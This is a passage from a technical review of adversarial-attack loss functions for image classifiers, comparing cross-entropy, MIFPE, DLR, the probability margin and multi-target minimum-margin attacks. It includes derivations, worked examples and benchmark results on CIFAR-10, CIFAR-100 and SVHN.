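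Their own test of precision is evidence against this. Moving from 16 to 32 and then 64 bits shifted the value of T at which the attack collapsed, but otherwise hardly changed the results. Rounding errors are about four trillion times smaller in 64-bit than in 16-bit, so if they were the main reason for weak attacks below the collapse point, higher precision should have helped. The errors also seem too small to be the main cause. In single precision, rounding changes the true class's coefficient by at most about 0.2% at a lead of 10, and by far less at smaller leads, which can reverse the sign only for pixels where the pushes almost cancel.

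Changing T also changes the weights w_i, and this may explain the benefit better. Suppose the cat image's logits are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, so dog is close to overtaking cat. Ordinary cross-entropy still splits its gradient weight 62% to 38% between dog and fox, because their logits differ by 0.5 as before. Δ is 0.1, so MIFPE with T = 1 multiplies the logits by ten, and dog's share rises to 99.3%. As an image approaches the decision boundary, MIFPE's gradient direction approaches that of the margin loss, provided that one rival class is clearly ahead of the others. Further from the boundary, MIFPE spreads the weight over several rivals.

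Yu and Xu also observed that, on images where PGD failed with cross-entropy but succeeded with MIFPE, the margin under cross-entropy fell quickly to just above zero and stayed there, while under MIFPE it continued smoothly below zero. They attribute this to rounding errors that grow near the boundary. A gradient divided among several rival classes could cause the same stall, since an image can have the highest cross-entropy in its neighbourhood and still be correctly classified.

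In another test, they scaled the TRADES network's logits so that only a chosen number of classes kept a non-zero probability. PGD became stronger as that number increased, and they infer that discarding logits, as the margin loss does, weakens an attack. The scaling also changed the relative weights of the remaining classes, so the test does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

### The 2025 analysis of relative errors

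MIFPE's value of T = 1 came from experiments. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the best value mathematically. They rewrite the cross-entropy gradient in terms of the gaps between successively ranked logits. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the gap that matters is the one between the true class and its strongest rival. After rescaling by c = t/Δ, its coefficient has the size

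c · (1 − p_y), with p_y computed from the rescaled logits.

They assume a fixed worst-case rounding error, 2^−23 in single precision. The relative error is then smallest when the coefficient is largest. A small t makes c small, and a large t makes 1 − p_y small, so the best value lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S),

where B = Σ exp(c(z_j − z_y)) and S = Σ (z_j − z_y) exp(c(z_j − z_y)).

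B and S depend on t, so finding t* requires solving the equation numerically. With two classes it simplifies to t = 1 + e^−t, whose solution is 1.28. For the ten-class logits that Yu and colleagues use as an illustration, the solution is also about 1.28, and the error bound at T = 1 is only about 3% above its minimum. The theory therefore supports the earlier choice of T = 1 but leaves little room to improve on it. Yu and colleagues call the gains of their new loss, T-MIFPE, over MIFPE modest.

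A different scale is best after an untargeted attack has succeeded, or before a targeted attack has. In both cases the relevant coefficients keep growing with t, so T-MIFPE raises t until one of the probabilities it needs is about to underflow, but never sets t below 1. After a targeted attack succeeds, the best scale comes from the equation for t*. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, for which the scale after success does not affect robust accuracy.

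The assumption of a fixed error suits the subtraction 1 − p_y, where two numbers close to 1 cancel. It is too pessimistic for small numbers stored directly, such as the rival's coefficient in the worked example, which was accurate to about seven digits. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, and the analysis bounds the gradient's error but does not show how often that error changes a sign.

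### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein drew a different lesson from their rescaling experiment. Adding the same constant to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive constant, leaves the predicted class unchanged. They wanted a loss that these changes do not affect either. Cross-entropy and the margin loss both pass the test for shifting and fail it for rescaling. They proposed the difference of logits ratio:

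DLR = −(z_y − z_s) / (z_π1 − z_π3),

where π1 and π3 are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ten, and the ratio stays the same. The denominator is a difference as well, so shifts also cancel.

For a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0. It approaches 0 when the highest wrong-class logit nears the true-class logit while the next-highest wrong-class logit stays lower. Croce and Hein intended the denominator to favour such images, because a single wrong class is then close to becoming the prediction.

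The gradient shows how this works. Let r be the class with the third-largest logit, d the denominator and ρ the margin divided by d. While the image is still correctly classified,

∇DLR = [g_s − (1 − ρ) g_y − ρ g_r] / d.

DLR pushes the strongest rival up and splits a downward push of the same total size between the true class and the third class. For the original cat image, d is 1.5 and ρ is two-thirds, so DLR pushes fox down twice as hard as cat. Near the boundary, ρ approaches zero and the gradient direction approaches that of the margin loss. Far from the boundary, part of the downward push falls on the third class, which might otherwise have become the easiest misclassification to reach.

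Neither DLR nor the margin loss contains exponentials, so their gradients do not vanish as p_y approaches 1. Multiplying all logits by a constant changes only the length of the margin loss's gradient, which the sign function discards. Croce and Hein correctly note that an extreme rescaling could in principle also defeat the margin loss, but it would have to make the network's own gradients overflow or underflow. For ordinary networks, the two losses differ mainly in DLR's push on the third class.

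Attacks with a fixed target t use a modified version:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

The change prevents the gradient from being zero when the true class ranks first and the target third. The original denominator would then equal z_y − z_t, so the loss would be −1 regardless of the gap between the two logits.

### Targeted cross-entropy and the probability margin

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, measure the margin in probabilities:

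probability margin = p_s − p_y = (exp(z_s) − exp(z_y)) / Σ exp(z_j).

They relate it to the other scores through targeted cross-entropy, which in their version takes the strongest rival as the target. The attack maximises log p_s, whose gradient is

∇ log p_s = (1 − p_s) g_s − Σ p_i g_i (the sum over i ≠ s).

Following this gradient raises the strongest rival's logit and lowers those of the true class and the other rivals. When the classifier is confident in the true class, with p_y near 1 and p_s near 0, the gradient is close to g_s − g_y, the gradient of the margin loss. It vanishes only when p_s approaches 1, by which time the attack has succeeded.

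Adding the two forms of cross-entropy gives the margin loss exactly, because the logarithms of the sum cancel:

−log p_y + log p_s = (−z_y + log Σ exp(z_j)) + (z_s − log Σ exp(z_j)) = z_s − z_y.

For the cat image, cross-entropy pushes the fox logit up with a weight of 0.140, and targeted cross-entropy pushes it down with the same weight. The fox terms cancel when the two gradients are added, leaving only the terms for cat and dog.

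The second identity follows from the rule that the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p:

∇(p_s − p_y) = p_y · ∇CE + p_s · ∇ log p_s.

The probability margin therefore combines the same two gradients as the margin loss, but weights them by p_y and p_s instead of equally. Written out in full, its gradient is

p_s g_s − p_y g_y + (p_y − p_s) · Σ p_j g_j.

Before misclassification, p_y is larger than p_s, so the last term also raises the other rivals' logits. This effect shrinks to zero as p_s approaches p_y, and at a tie the gradient points in exactly the same direction as that of the margin loss. After misclassification, the last term lowers the other rivals' logits. Like MIFPE, the probability margin raises several rivals' logits when the input is far from the boundary and concentrates on one rival when it is close.

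The weights below are for the original cat image, with dog as the strongest rival. Each row sums to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all of these scores unchanged.

| Score that the attack maximises | Cat (true class) | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.37 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | −0.63 | +0.77 | −0.14 |
| Margin loss | −1 | +1 | 0 |
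| DLR | −0.22 | +0.67 | −0.44 |
| Probability margin | −0.38 | +0.32 | +0.06 |

Xie and colleagues argue that the weighted combination makes the probability margin more effective than the margin loss, because it takes other rivals into account while still giving the strongest the most weight. The identity proves only how the gradients are related; the evidence that this mixture finds more adversarial examples comes from their experiments.

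The probability margin also has the vanishing gradient that the margin loss avoids. When p_y is near 1, the first term in the identity is a cross-entropy gradient close to zero times a weight close to 1, and the second is a gradient of normal size times p_s, which is close to zero. The gradient therefore shrinks in proportion to 1 − p_y, and rounding can distort or erase it, as it does for cross-entropy. On a network with leads in the thousands, the probability margin would fail unless the tester first rescaled the logits.

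The margin loss has a different numerical weakness. The gradient of one of its two terms can be much larger than the other's and dominate the search direction, a problem known as imbalanced gradients.

### How rescaling affects the ranking of candidates

An attack also uses its score to choose which candidate to keep, and there the size of the score matters. Multiplying all logits by one positive constant multiplies every margin by that constant, so the ranking of candidates by margin stays the same. DLR does not change at all. Cross-entropy can change its ranking, as the three versions of the cat image show:

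| Image | CE | CE with logits ×10 | Margin loss | DLR | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (correct) | 0.46 | 0.00005 | −1.0 | −0.67 | −0.40 |
| Version A (wrong) | 0.99 | 3.05 | +0.3 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Version B (correct) | 1.03 | 0.55 | −0.1 | −1.00 | −0.03 |

Multiplying the logits by ten moves the misclassified version A above version B in the cross-entropy ranking. At this larger scale, the wrong class with the largest logit dominates the sum inside cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy ranking moves closer to the margin ranking.

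DLR divides the margin loss by the gap d, which differs between candidates. This preserves the sign of the loss but reverses the margin's ranking of the correctly classified images here. Version B is only 0.1 logits from a mistake, yet it has the lowest possible DLR because dog and fox tie for second place, which makes the numerator equal the denominator. The original image ranks above it despite being a full logit from a mistake, so APGD, which resumes from its best point, would go back to the original.

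The probability margin can reorder candidates too. Suppose one image has a single serious rival class 0.5 logits behind the true class, while another has nine rivals, all 1 logit behind. The first image is closer to a mistake in logits, but the probability margin ranks the second higher, at −0.15 against −0.24. Multiplying all the logits by ten would reverse this order, so even a constant factor can change the probability margin's ranking.

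MIFPE's gradient steers the search well, but its value is poor for ranking candidates. With two classes and T = 1, the value is 0.31 for every correctly classified image and 1.31 for every misclassified one, whatever the margin, because the rescaling always sets the gap between the two logits to 1. With more classes, the value can even fall as an image approaches the boundary. For example, it drops from 0.46 to 0.32 when the cat image's logits change from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. An attack that uses MIFPE therefore needs another score, such as the margin, to choose which failed candidate to keep.

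Gao and colleagues compared seven ways of rescaling the logits in the targeted margin and found that leaving them unscaled worked best. Different rescalings also succeeded on different images, so a tester with spare computing time can succeed on more images by running more than one.

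## Attacking each rival class separately: the argument and the algorithm

The gradient of the margin loss points towards the wrong class with the largest logit at the current step. That class's logit may not exceed the true class's anywhere in the perturbation set. An attack that keeps raising it will then end at a correctly classified image, even if the image could have been misclassified as another class. Multi-target attacks avoid this by running a separate search for each rival class and keeping that rival fixed throughout the search.

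### A search that starts on the wrong side

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. The numbers here are invented, but the structure is theirs. The attacker may choose any t between −1 and 1, the true class is class 0, and the two rivals differ from it by

z_1 − z_0 = −0.5 + 0.4t

z_2 − z_0 = −0.5 − 0.8t.

Class 1 comes closest at t = 1, where it still trails by 0.1. Class 2 leads by 0.3 at t = −1. Adversarial examples therefore exist, but the model assigns all of them to class 2.

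The margin loss is the larger of the two differences. Its graph is a V with its lowest point at t = 0. If the search starts to the right of zero, class 1 is the strongest rival, so the search moves right and stops at t = 1, where the classifier is correct. If it starts to the left, class 2 is the strongest rival, so the search moves left to t = −1 and succeeds. A uniformly random start succeeds half the time, so at least one of two starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. A multi-target attack also uses two runs, but it uses one for each rival class. The run for class 1 fails, but the run for class 2 reaches t = −1 from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

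In a more extreme case from the same paper, the class that can win is the strongest rival over only a small part of the range, and an attack with two random starts succeeds 25% of the time. Each start therefore succeeds about 13% of the time, so ten starts would succeed only 76% of the time.

Neither case contradicts the proposition that the lowest margin reveals an adversarial example whenever one exists. The lowest margin is at t = −1, but a search for it can move away from it. Cross-entropy has the same weakness. In the invented example, its graph is also a valley, with its lowest point near t = 0.58, so 79% of random starts lead to the adversarial example. It does better than the margin loss because the steep slope of class 2 affects the gradient even where class 1 is ahead. With a shallower slope for the winning class, cross-entropy can do worse than the margin loss.

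### Random linear classifiers

To find out how often this happens, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers. They drew every weight and bias uniformly between −1 and 1, placed the original input at zero and let the attacker move it by up to 1. The true class was whichever had the largest logit at zero. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found an adversarial example for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. The multi-target attack found one for all of them.

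PGD succeeded on 92.39% of the inputs where only one of the two rivals could win, and on 100% of those where both could. It never failed on the second group because of the geometry of a single input. If the two rivals win at opposite ends of the range, either direction leads to a mistake, and if they win at the same end, both slopes lead there. The percentages imply that only one rival could win on about half of the attackable inputs.

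Gowal and colleagues repeated the test with more classes, giving PGD one restart per rival class. PGD again did worse when fewer rivals could outscore the true class. The researchers call a small number of such rivals the hallmark of a good classifier. If so, the untargeted attack would be least reliable on the networks that testers most want to measure accurately.

### The theorem for linear models

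Their Theorem 3.1 generalises the example to any number of inputs and classes. It assumes a linear classifier and a convex perturbation set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its members, as ℓ∞ and Euclidean balls do. Under these conditions, a multi-target attack with at least one run per rival always finds an optimal adversarial input.

The proof relies on the difference z_t − z_y being linear for a fixed rival t. On a convex set, every local maximum of a linear function is a global one, so gradient ascent reaches the highest value from any start. The margin loss at each input is the largest of these differences across all rivals. Its maximum is therefore also the maximum of one rival's difference, and the search for that rival finds it. The margin loss itself is convex and can have several local maxima within the set, so an untargeted ascent can end at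 different ones depending on where it starts.

For an ℓ∞ ball, ignoring the limits on pixel brightness, the result of each search even has a formula:

highest z_t − z_y = (z_t − z_y at the original image) + ε · Σ |∂(z_t − z_y)/∂x_i|,

where the sum runs over all pixels. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that helps class t. An attacker on a linear classifier could compute this value for each rival and take the largest, without any search.

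"Optimal" must mean "with the lowest margin" here. The theorem also mentions cross-entropy, but the input with the highest cross-entropy does not always have the lowest margin. In the two-dimensional classifier of Robey and colleagues, for example, the two inputs differ, and the one with the highest cross-entropy is correctly classified.

### Curved networks and counterexamples

Theorem 3.2 extends the result to networks that are linear within the perturbation set, even if they are nonlinear elsewhere. No deep network satisfies this exactly, but adversarially trained ones can come close. Gowal and colleagues tested how close by computing the logits' gradients at a hundred random points around each of ten test images. In a linear network, each logit would have the same gradient at all hundred points. The gradients were nearly constant for three robust CIFAR-10 networks but varied much more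 for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The attack results fit this pattern. For the same number of gradient steps, the multi-target attack was stronger than ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and slightly weaker on the MNIST network. A smaller MNIST network behaved more linearly, and the multi-target attack did better on it.

For other networks, Gowal and colleagues consider the set of all logit vectors that the attacker can produce. They argue that the guarantee still holds if this set is convex. That condition is too weak, because the search moves through pixels, not logits. Near-linearity of the logits in the pixels protects a targeted search from stopping early, but convexity of the set does not. For example, suppose a classifier has two classes and a single input pixel, and the true class's logit is always zero. As the pixel changes, the rival's logit covers an unbroken interval, which is convex.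 But the logit may rise and fall several times along the way, and a gradient search can stop at any of its peaks.

When the perturbation set is not convex, either attack can be the better one. Gowal and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes. In their first setting, the untargeted attack reaches the worst-case input from a larger area of starting points than the multi-target attack. When they shift the original input slightly, the multi-target attack reaches it from the larger area.

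An untargeted attack can succeed where separate targeted attacks fail, because following a rival that never overtakes the true class may take the search past an obstacle. Suppose class 2 overtakes the true class at the right-hand end of a range, but its logit dips before it rises. A search for class 2 that starts to the left of the dip moves left and fails. If class 1 is the strongest rival at that starting point and its logit rises steadily to the right, an untargeted search follows class 1 to the right, switches to class 2 once class 2 has the higher logit, and succeeds. A separate search for class 1 might stop where that class's logit peaks, before class 2 has overtaken the true class.

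Since neither attack is always better, Gowal and colleagues also tried a combination that alternates between the separate logit differences and the ordinary margin loss. With ten classes, it needs ten runs instead of nine, or about 11% more computation.

### From every rival to a few

The full multi-target attack needs K − 1 runs per image: nine for CIFAR-10, 99 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and 999 for ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues kept their comparisons fair by giving each target fewer restarts, so that the total number of gradient steps matched that of ordinary PGD. They also proposed attacking only the T rivals with the largest logits. The minimum-margin (MM) attack of Gao and colleagues builds on this idea and proceeds as follows:

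1. Run the classifier on the unaltered image and rank the wrong classes by their probability.
2. Choose the highest-ranked class that the attack has not yet tried, and call it t. The published pseudocode starts the search at the original image, although the experiments added random noise first.
3. Take gradient steps that lower the targeted margin z_y − z_t, projecting each result back into the perturbation set. Store the image with the lowest targeted margin found in this run.
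4. At preset checkpoints, decide whether progress has stalled. If it has, halve the step size and resume from the stored image.
5. After the last step, check whether the classifier makes a mistake. If it does, stop. Otherwise return to step 2, until the attack has tried K_s classes.

The attack uses APGD's test for stalled progress. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint lowered the targeted margin, or if neither the step size nor the lowest margin found has changed since that checkpoint. Large early steps therefore cover much of the perturbation set, and smaller later steps refine the best candidate.

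Gao and colleagues define three versions:

| Version | Rival classes tried (K_s) | Steps per class | Maximum steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM3 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| MM5 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| MM+ | 9 | 100 | 900 |

MM+ attacks all nine rival classes on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 99 on CIFAR-100. The maximum computation for all three versions does not grow with the number of classes. In the worst case, MM3 takes three times as many steps as 20-step PGD.

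The stopping test in the published pseudocode has a mistake. It finds the most probable of the remaining wrong classes and stops the attack if that class is not the true one. The true class is never among them, so the attack would always stop after one rival. The intended rule, given in the paper's text, is to stop only after a success. The experiments must have used something like this rule, because MM3 and MM5 gave different results, and the printed test would have made them the same attack.

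Gao and colleagues attribute part of the attack's strength to its self-adjusting step size. Their results for one CIFAR-10 network suggest that a well-chosen fixed step gives most of this benefit. With three targets and 20 steps, robust accuracy was 48.23% with a fixed step of 0.003 and 46.92% with a fixed step of 2/255 (about 0.008). The self-adjusting version lowered it only slightly further, to 46.69%, but with it the tester does not have to find a good step size for each network.

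### How much the shortcut misses

Gao and colleagues compared attacking three or five rival classes with attacking all of them, to measure what the attack loses by skipping some. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with ten digit classes.

| Dataset | Rivals tried | Share of the full attack's success | Share of its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 9 | 99.13% | 33.58% |
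| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 9 | 99.78% | 55.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 of 99 | 99.49% | 3.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 of 99 | 99.82% | 5.07% |
| SVHN | 3 of 9 | 98.78% | 33.33% |
| SVHN | 5 of 9 | 99.67% | 55.49% |

The times nearly match the fractions of rivals tried, so they reflect the selection of targets alone. Stopping after a success saves more time. With both shortcuts, MM3 needs 23.64% of the full attack's time on CIFAR-10, 22.22% on SVHN and 1.49% on CIFAR-100. Stopping early helps most on CIFAR-100, where it halves the remaining time, because the network there is less robust and the first run succeeds on more images. An image that resists the attack always needs all three runs.

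A loss of about 1% can matter when defences are close. On CIFAR-10, trying three rivals instead of nine raised the measured robust accuracy by 0.42 percentage points, from 47.81% to 48.23%. Two neighbouring networks in Robey and colleagues' list of leading CIFAR-10 defences differ by 0.47 points under AutoAttack. The shortcut would change the order of two such networks only if it missed more adversarial examples on one than on the other, but a tester cannot know whether it did without running the full attack.

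The attack misses an image when none of the three highest-ranked rivals leads to a success but a lower-ranked one does. This can happen because the ranking uses probabilities at the original image, which show how far behind each rival starts but not how much the attacker can narrow the gap. Suppose the logit for dog is 1.0 below the logit for cat, and the logit for fox is 1.5 below it. If the attacker can narrow the gap by at most 0.8 for dog but by 2.0 for fox, only fox can overtake cat. An attack limited to the top-ranked rival would target dog and fail.

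Gao and colleagues tested whether ranking the rivals after a preliminary attack would be better. They altered the image with either a single gradient step (the fast gradient sign method) or 20 steps of PGD, ranked the rivals at the altered image, and then ran the three-target attack. The table gives the resulting robust accuracies, with the nine-target attack for comparison.

| Dataset | Ranked at the original image | Ranked after one step | Ranked after 20 steps | Nine targets |
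|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.23% | 48.05% | 47.92% | 47.81% |
| SVHN | 52.45% | 52.07% | 51.97% | 51.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.92% | 23.63% | 23.57% | 23.51% |

They describe the improvements as limited and recommend the original image because it needs no extra computation. The improvements are small in absolute terms, but the gap between three and nine targets is also small. A single extra step removes 43% of that gap on CIFAR-10, 62% on SVHN and 71% on CIFAR-100. The step adds one gradient computation to an attack that may already use 60, so it seems worthwhile when accuracy matters.

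Another way to rank the rivals is to use the gradients as well as the logits to estimate how quickly each rival's logit can catch up with that of the true class. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the formula for linear classifiers predicts the highest value that each z_t − z_y can reach. According to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), two older attacks, DeepFool and FAB, use a linear estimate like this to choose their target at every step. MALT makes its estimate only once, at the starting point, and keeps the resulting targets. Because it uses gradients, MALT can rank fox above dog in the example, but it must compute a gradient for each class it considers.

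### Which image each attack returns

An attack that runs several searches must choose which resulting image to return. The choice affects the margin of the returned image, but it does not affect robust accuracy as long as the attack returns a misclassified image whenever it has found one. Three attacks that use the margin make this choice differently.

Gao and colleagues write that the reliable method is to minimise the targeted margin for each rival class and take the most adversarial result. But the pseudocode for their MM attack clears the stored image whenever it moves to a new class, never compares images from different classes, and stops after the first class that yields a mistake. The attack therefore returns the first success, which may not be the lowest-margin input that they define as the most adversarial example. If no class yields a mistake, the attack keeps only the image from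 the last class tried, even if an earlier class came closer to one.

The first success is the first successful class, not the first misclassified image. The pseudocode runs all the steps for a class before testing for success, so the search keeps lowering the targeted margin after the first misclassification. The pseudocode does not specify whether the attack then returns the stored best image or the last one. Returning the last one could lose a misclassified image found earlier.

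**BETA** ("best targeted attack"), by Robey and colleagues, starts one perturbation for each rival class j and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the negative margin M_j = z_j − z_y, using a standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop. Once every search has finished, BETA returns the perturbation with the largest final M_j. It never stops early, so running T steps for each of the K − 1 rivals always takes T(K − 1) gradient computations per image.

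BETA's rule is closer to the definition of the most adversarial example because it compares all the classes. However, it uses only the final image of each search, so it can miss a lower margin from an earlier step. It also evaluates each image only by that search's target class. If the search for fox raises dog above cat, BETA does not count that as a success for the fox search. The search for dog will usually find the same weakness, but it is not guaranteed to.

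For training, Robey and colleagues also propose a version that uses the perturbations for all the rivals instead of only the most adversarial one. It weights each perturbation in proportion to exp(μM_j), where μ is a positive constant. If μ is large, nearly all the weight goes to the most adversarial perturbation. Rivals with the same M_j get equal weight.

**Minimum-margin AutoAttack.** *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines a robust classifier with a more accurate but fragile one. Its parameters are set partly by how confident the robust classifier remains under attack, which requires margins even for images on which the attack fails. The standard AutoAttack software records an altered image only when the classifier gets it wrong, so it could not supply those margins.

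They therefore modified AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, one of which maximises cross-entropy and the other the targeted DLR loss. The modified attack computes the margin at every step and always returns the image with the lowest margin found by either attack. It leaves out AutoAttack's other two components, FAB and Square, which are much slower and, on these classifiers, rarely succeeded where APGD had failed. The attack uses the margin only to choose which image to keep. Its searches still maximise cross-entropy or the DLR loss, so they may never reach the regions where the margin is lowest.

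Bai and colleagues measure the margin in probabilities instead of logits. Their definition subtracts the highest other probability from that of the predicted class. Read literally, this is the gap between the top two classes and can never be negative, yet they interpret a negative value as a successful attack. The definition works if the class stays fixed at the prediction for the original image, which is the true class for images that the classifier gets right.

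### One image under the three rules

Suppose the cat image from the first section has a fourth possible class, wolf, and the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog, 0.5 for fox and 0.2 for wolf. The MM attack therefore tries dog, fox and wolf in that order. The table gives invented margins m for three targeted searches of 20 steps each. At each point where m is measured, the target is also the strongest rival.

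| Target class | Lowest margin during the search | Margin at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Fox | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Wolf | −0.9 (at step 14) | −0.7 |

- The MM attack fails with dog, succeeds with fox and stops. It returns the fox image, with a margin of −0.2, after 40 steps. It never tries wolf.
- BETA completes all three searches, which takes 60 steps. It compares the last images and returns the wolf image with a margin of −0.7.
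- An attack that kept the lowest margin across all steps and searches, as minimum-margin AutoAttack does, would return the wolf image from step 14, with a margin of −0.9. (The real attack would follow different paths, since other losses steer it.)

All three count the image as one error, so they give the same robust accuracy, and the MM attack does so with a third less computation. The true m* could still be lower than −0.9.

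The rules also differ when every search fails. Suppose the searches against a more robust classifier end with margins of +0.3 for dog, +0.1 for fox and +0.6 for wolf, each the lowest its search reached. BETA and the margin-tracking rule both return the fox image, which is 0.1 logits from a mistake. The MM attack, following its pseudocode, returns the wolf image, with a margin of +0.6. The classifier still counts as robust on this example, but using the returned margin to measure how close the attack came to succeeding would overestimate the classifier's safety margin sixfold.

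### When the difference matters

A tester who only wants robust accuracy can stop at the first success and save time, but that success is the wrong output for studying how low the margin can go. Bai and colleagues' parameter search was such a study, and the MM attack would have given them margins that were too high. The lowest margin found is also the right output for comparison with a formal verifier's lower bound on m*, because it gives the narrowest gap between the attack's result and the bound.

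Adversarial training is a less clear case. Gao and colleagues also use MM3 to generate training images, and the training loss depends on which image the attack returns. Their network trains on the image from the first class for which the attack succeeds, or from the last class tried if none succeeds. BETA's training procedure uses the image from the class with the largest M_j whether or not any attack succeeds. Experiments would be needed to determine whether the network learns more from the lowest-margin image, since this does not follow from the definition.

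A tester could make the MM attack match its definition by storing the lowest m across all selected classes and removing the early stop. Each image would then require all K_s searches. The attack would still cover only the selected rivals, so the fourth-ranked rival could have a lower margin than any MM3 found.

### What was new in 2022

Most of the MM attack's components come from earlier work. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues attacked each unscaled logit difference separately, suggested limiting the targets to the highest-ranked rivals, and noted that the search could end at the first misclassification. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced the self-adjusting step size and a targeted attack on a rescaled logit difference. Their AutoAttack also runs its attacks in sequence and skips the remaining ones once an image is misclassified.

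Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the components already existed and say their contribution is combining the unscaled targeted margin with a self-adjusting step size. They also claim to be the first to attack rival classes one after another in order of probability, stopping after a success. The ordering refines the 2019 attack, whose pseudocode cycles through the target classes without ranking them, but the early stop is not new in itself.

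They attribute the earlier multi-target attack's limited influence to its poor performance, which they blame on a fixed step size. But Gowal and colleagues used the Adam optimiser and reduced the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001 on a preset schedule. Their attack was also stronger than ordinary PGD on every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet network they tested, and fell slightly behind only on MNIST. The 2022 attack's clearest advance was to reduce the computation for a multi-target search enough for routine use, with three targets and 20 steps each.

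## Controlled experiments: changing the score and keeping the attack

To measure how much the score matters on a trained network, researchers run one attack several times on the same network and images, changing only the score. The lowest robust accuracy they measure is the closest to the network's true robust accuracy.

A loss swap of this kind mainly tests how well a score guides the search, rather than how well it ranks failed candidates. The result also depends on the rest of the attack, since a step size that suits cross-entropy may not suit the margin, and a multi-target attack takes more steps than a single search unless the tester corrects for this. A different random start could also account for a small difference, such as 0.1 percentage points, which is ten images on a test set of 10,000.

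### Three losses in 20-step PGD

Gao and colleagues ran 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255 on adversarially trained networks for four datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images. They maximised cross-entropy, then the margin loss, which targets the highest-scoring wrong class at each step, and then the targeted margin loss for one wrong class at a time. The table gives their attack success rates, which include images the network misclassified before the attack.

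| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27% | 73.60% | 41.89% | 78.78% |
| Margin loss, untargeted | 49.13% | 74.55% | 45.08% | 81.19% |
| Targeted margins, one rival at a time | 51.36% | 76.52% | 47.56% | 82.97% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the untargeted margin gained between 0.9 and 3.2 points. Attacking the rivals separately added 1.8 to 2.5 more. On the two CIFAR datasets, about 70% of the total improvement came from separating the rivals. On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, more than half came from changing the score.

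The paper's CIFAR-10 figures are not fully consistent. The comparison of losses gives the targeted attack a success rate of 51.36%, but the tests of rescaling and step size both give 52.19% for what appears to be the same attack. The rates for cross-entropy and the untargeted margin also differ, by 0.59 and 0.92 points respectively. The three losses rank in the same order in both sets of figures, but the untargeted margin leads cross-entropy by 0.86 points in one and 1.19 in the other.

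### Giving both attacks the same number of steps

Each of the other attacks takes 20 steps, while an attack that runs 20 steps against each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes takes up to 180. Some of its advantage could therefore come from the extra computation.

The step-size tests by Gao and colleagues allow a rough check. A targeted attack on three rival classes, with 10 steps each (30 in total), left the CIFAR-10 network with 47.02% robust accuracy. The untargeted margin left it with 48.45% after 40 steps, and cross-entropy with 49.30%. On SVHN, the figures were 51.62%, 52.59% and 55.49%, respectively. The targeted attack left the lowest accuracy on both datasets with fewer steps, but it also had three random starts instead of one and used larger steps.

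Gowal and colleagues had made the comparison more carefully in 2019. They matched the number of gradient steps and favoured ordinary PGD by tuning its optimiser, step size and loss for each network, while keeping the multi-target attack's settings fixed. The table gives robust accuracy for their longest runs and for a further test on MNIST.

| Network | Gradient steps per image | Tuned PGD | Multi-target attack |
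|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| MNIST, their own large network | 180,000 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, their own small network | 180,000 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

On CIFAR-10, the multi-target attack led by about half a point, compared with about two points in the 20-step tests. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the networks differ, but we would expect a smaller gap if long searches with many restarts eventually find many of the adversarial examples that separate targets find quickly. Ordinary PGD still missed some of these examples, since it stopped improving as Gowal and colleagues added restarts. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, the multi-target attack with one restart per rival class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds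 of restarts.

On the larger MNIST networks, where the logits vary less linearly, restarts helped more than separate targets. With nine times as many steps, the multi-target attack nearly matched restarts on their own large network, at 92.05%.

Using equal budgets also changed the conclusion about a defence. On ImageNet, with ε = 16/255, a network with extra denoising layers appeared more robust under ordinary PGD than the same network without them. Under the multi-target attack, the two were about equally robust.

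These tests favour separate targets, but they are not evidence that the untargeted margin beats cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues write that the two losses perform about equally well on most models, with the margin slightly better in some cases.

### Step size and the size of the perturbation set

Gao and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 comparison with several step sizes. The table gives robust accuracy.

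| Step size and number | Cross-entropy | Untargeted margin | Nine targeted margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003, 20 steps | 51.14% | 49.95% | 47.81% |
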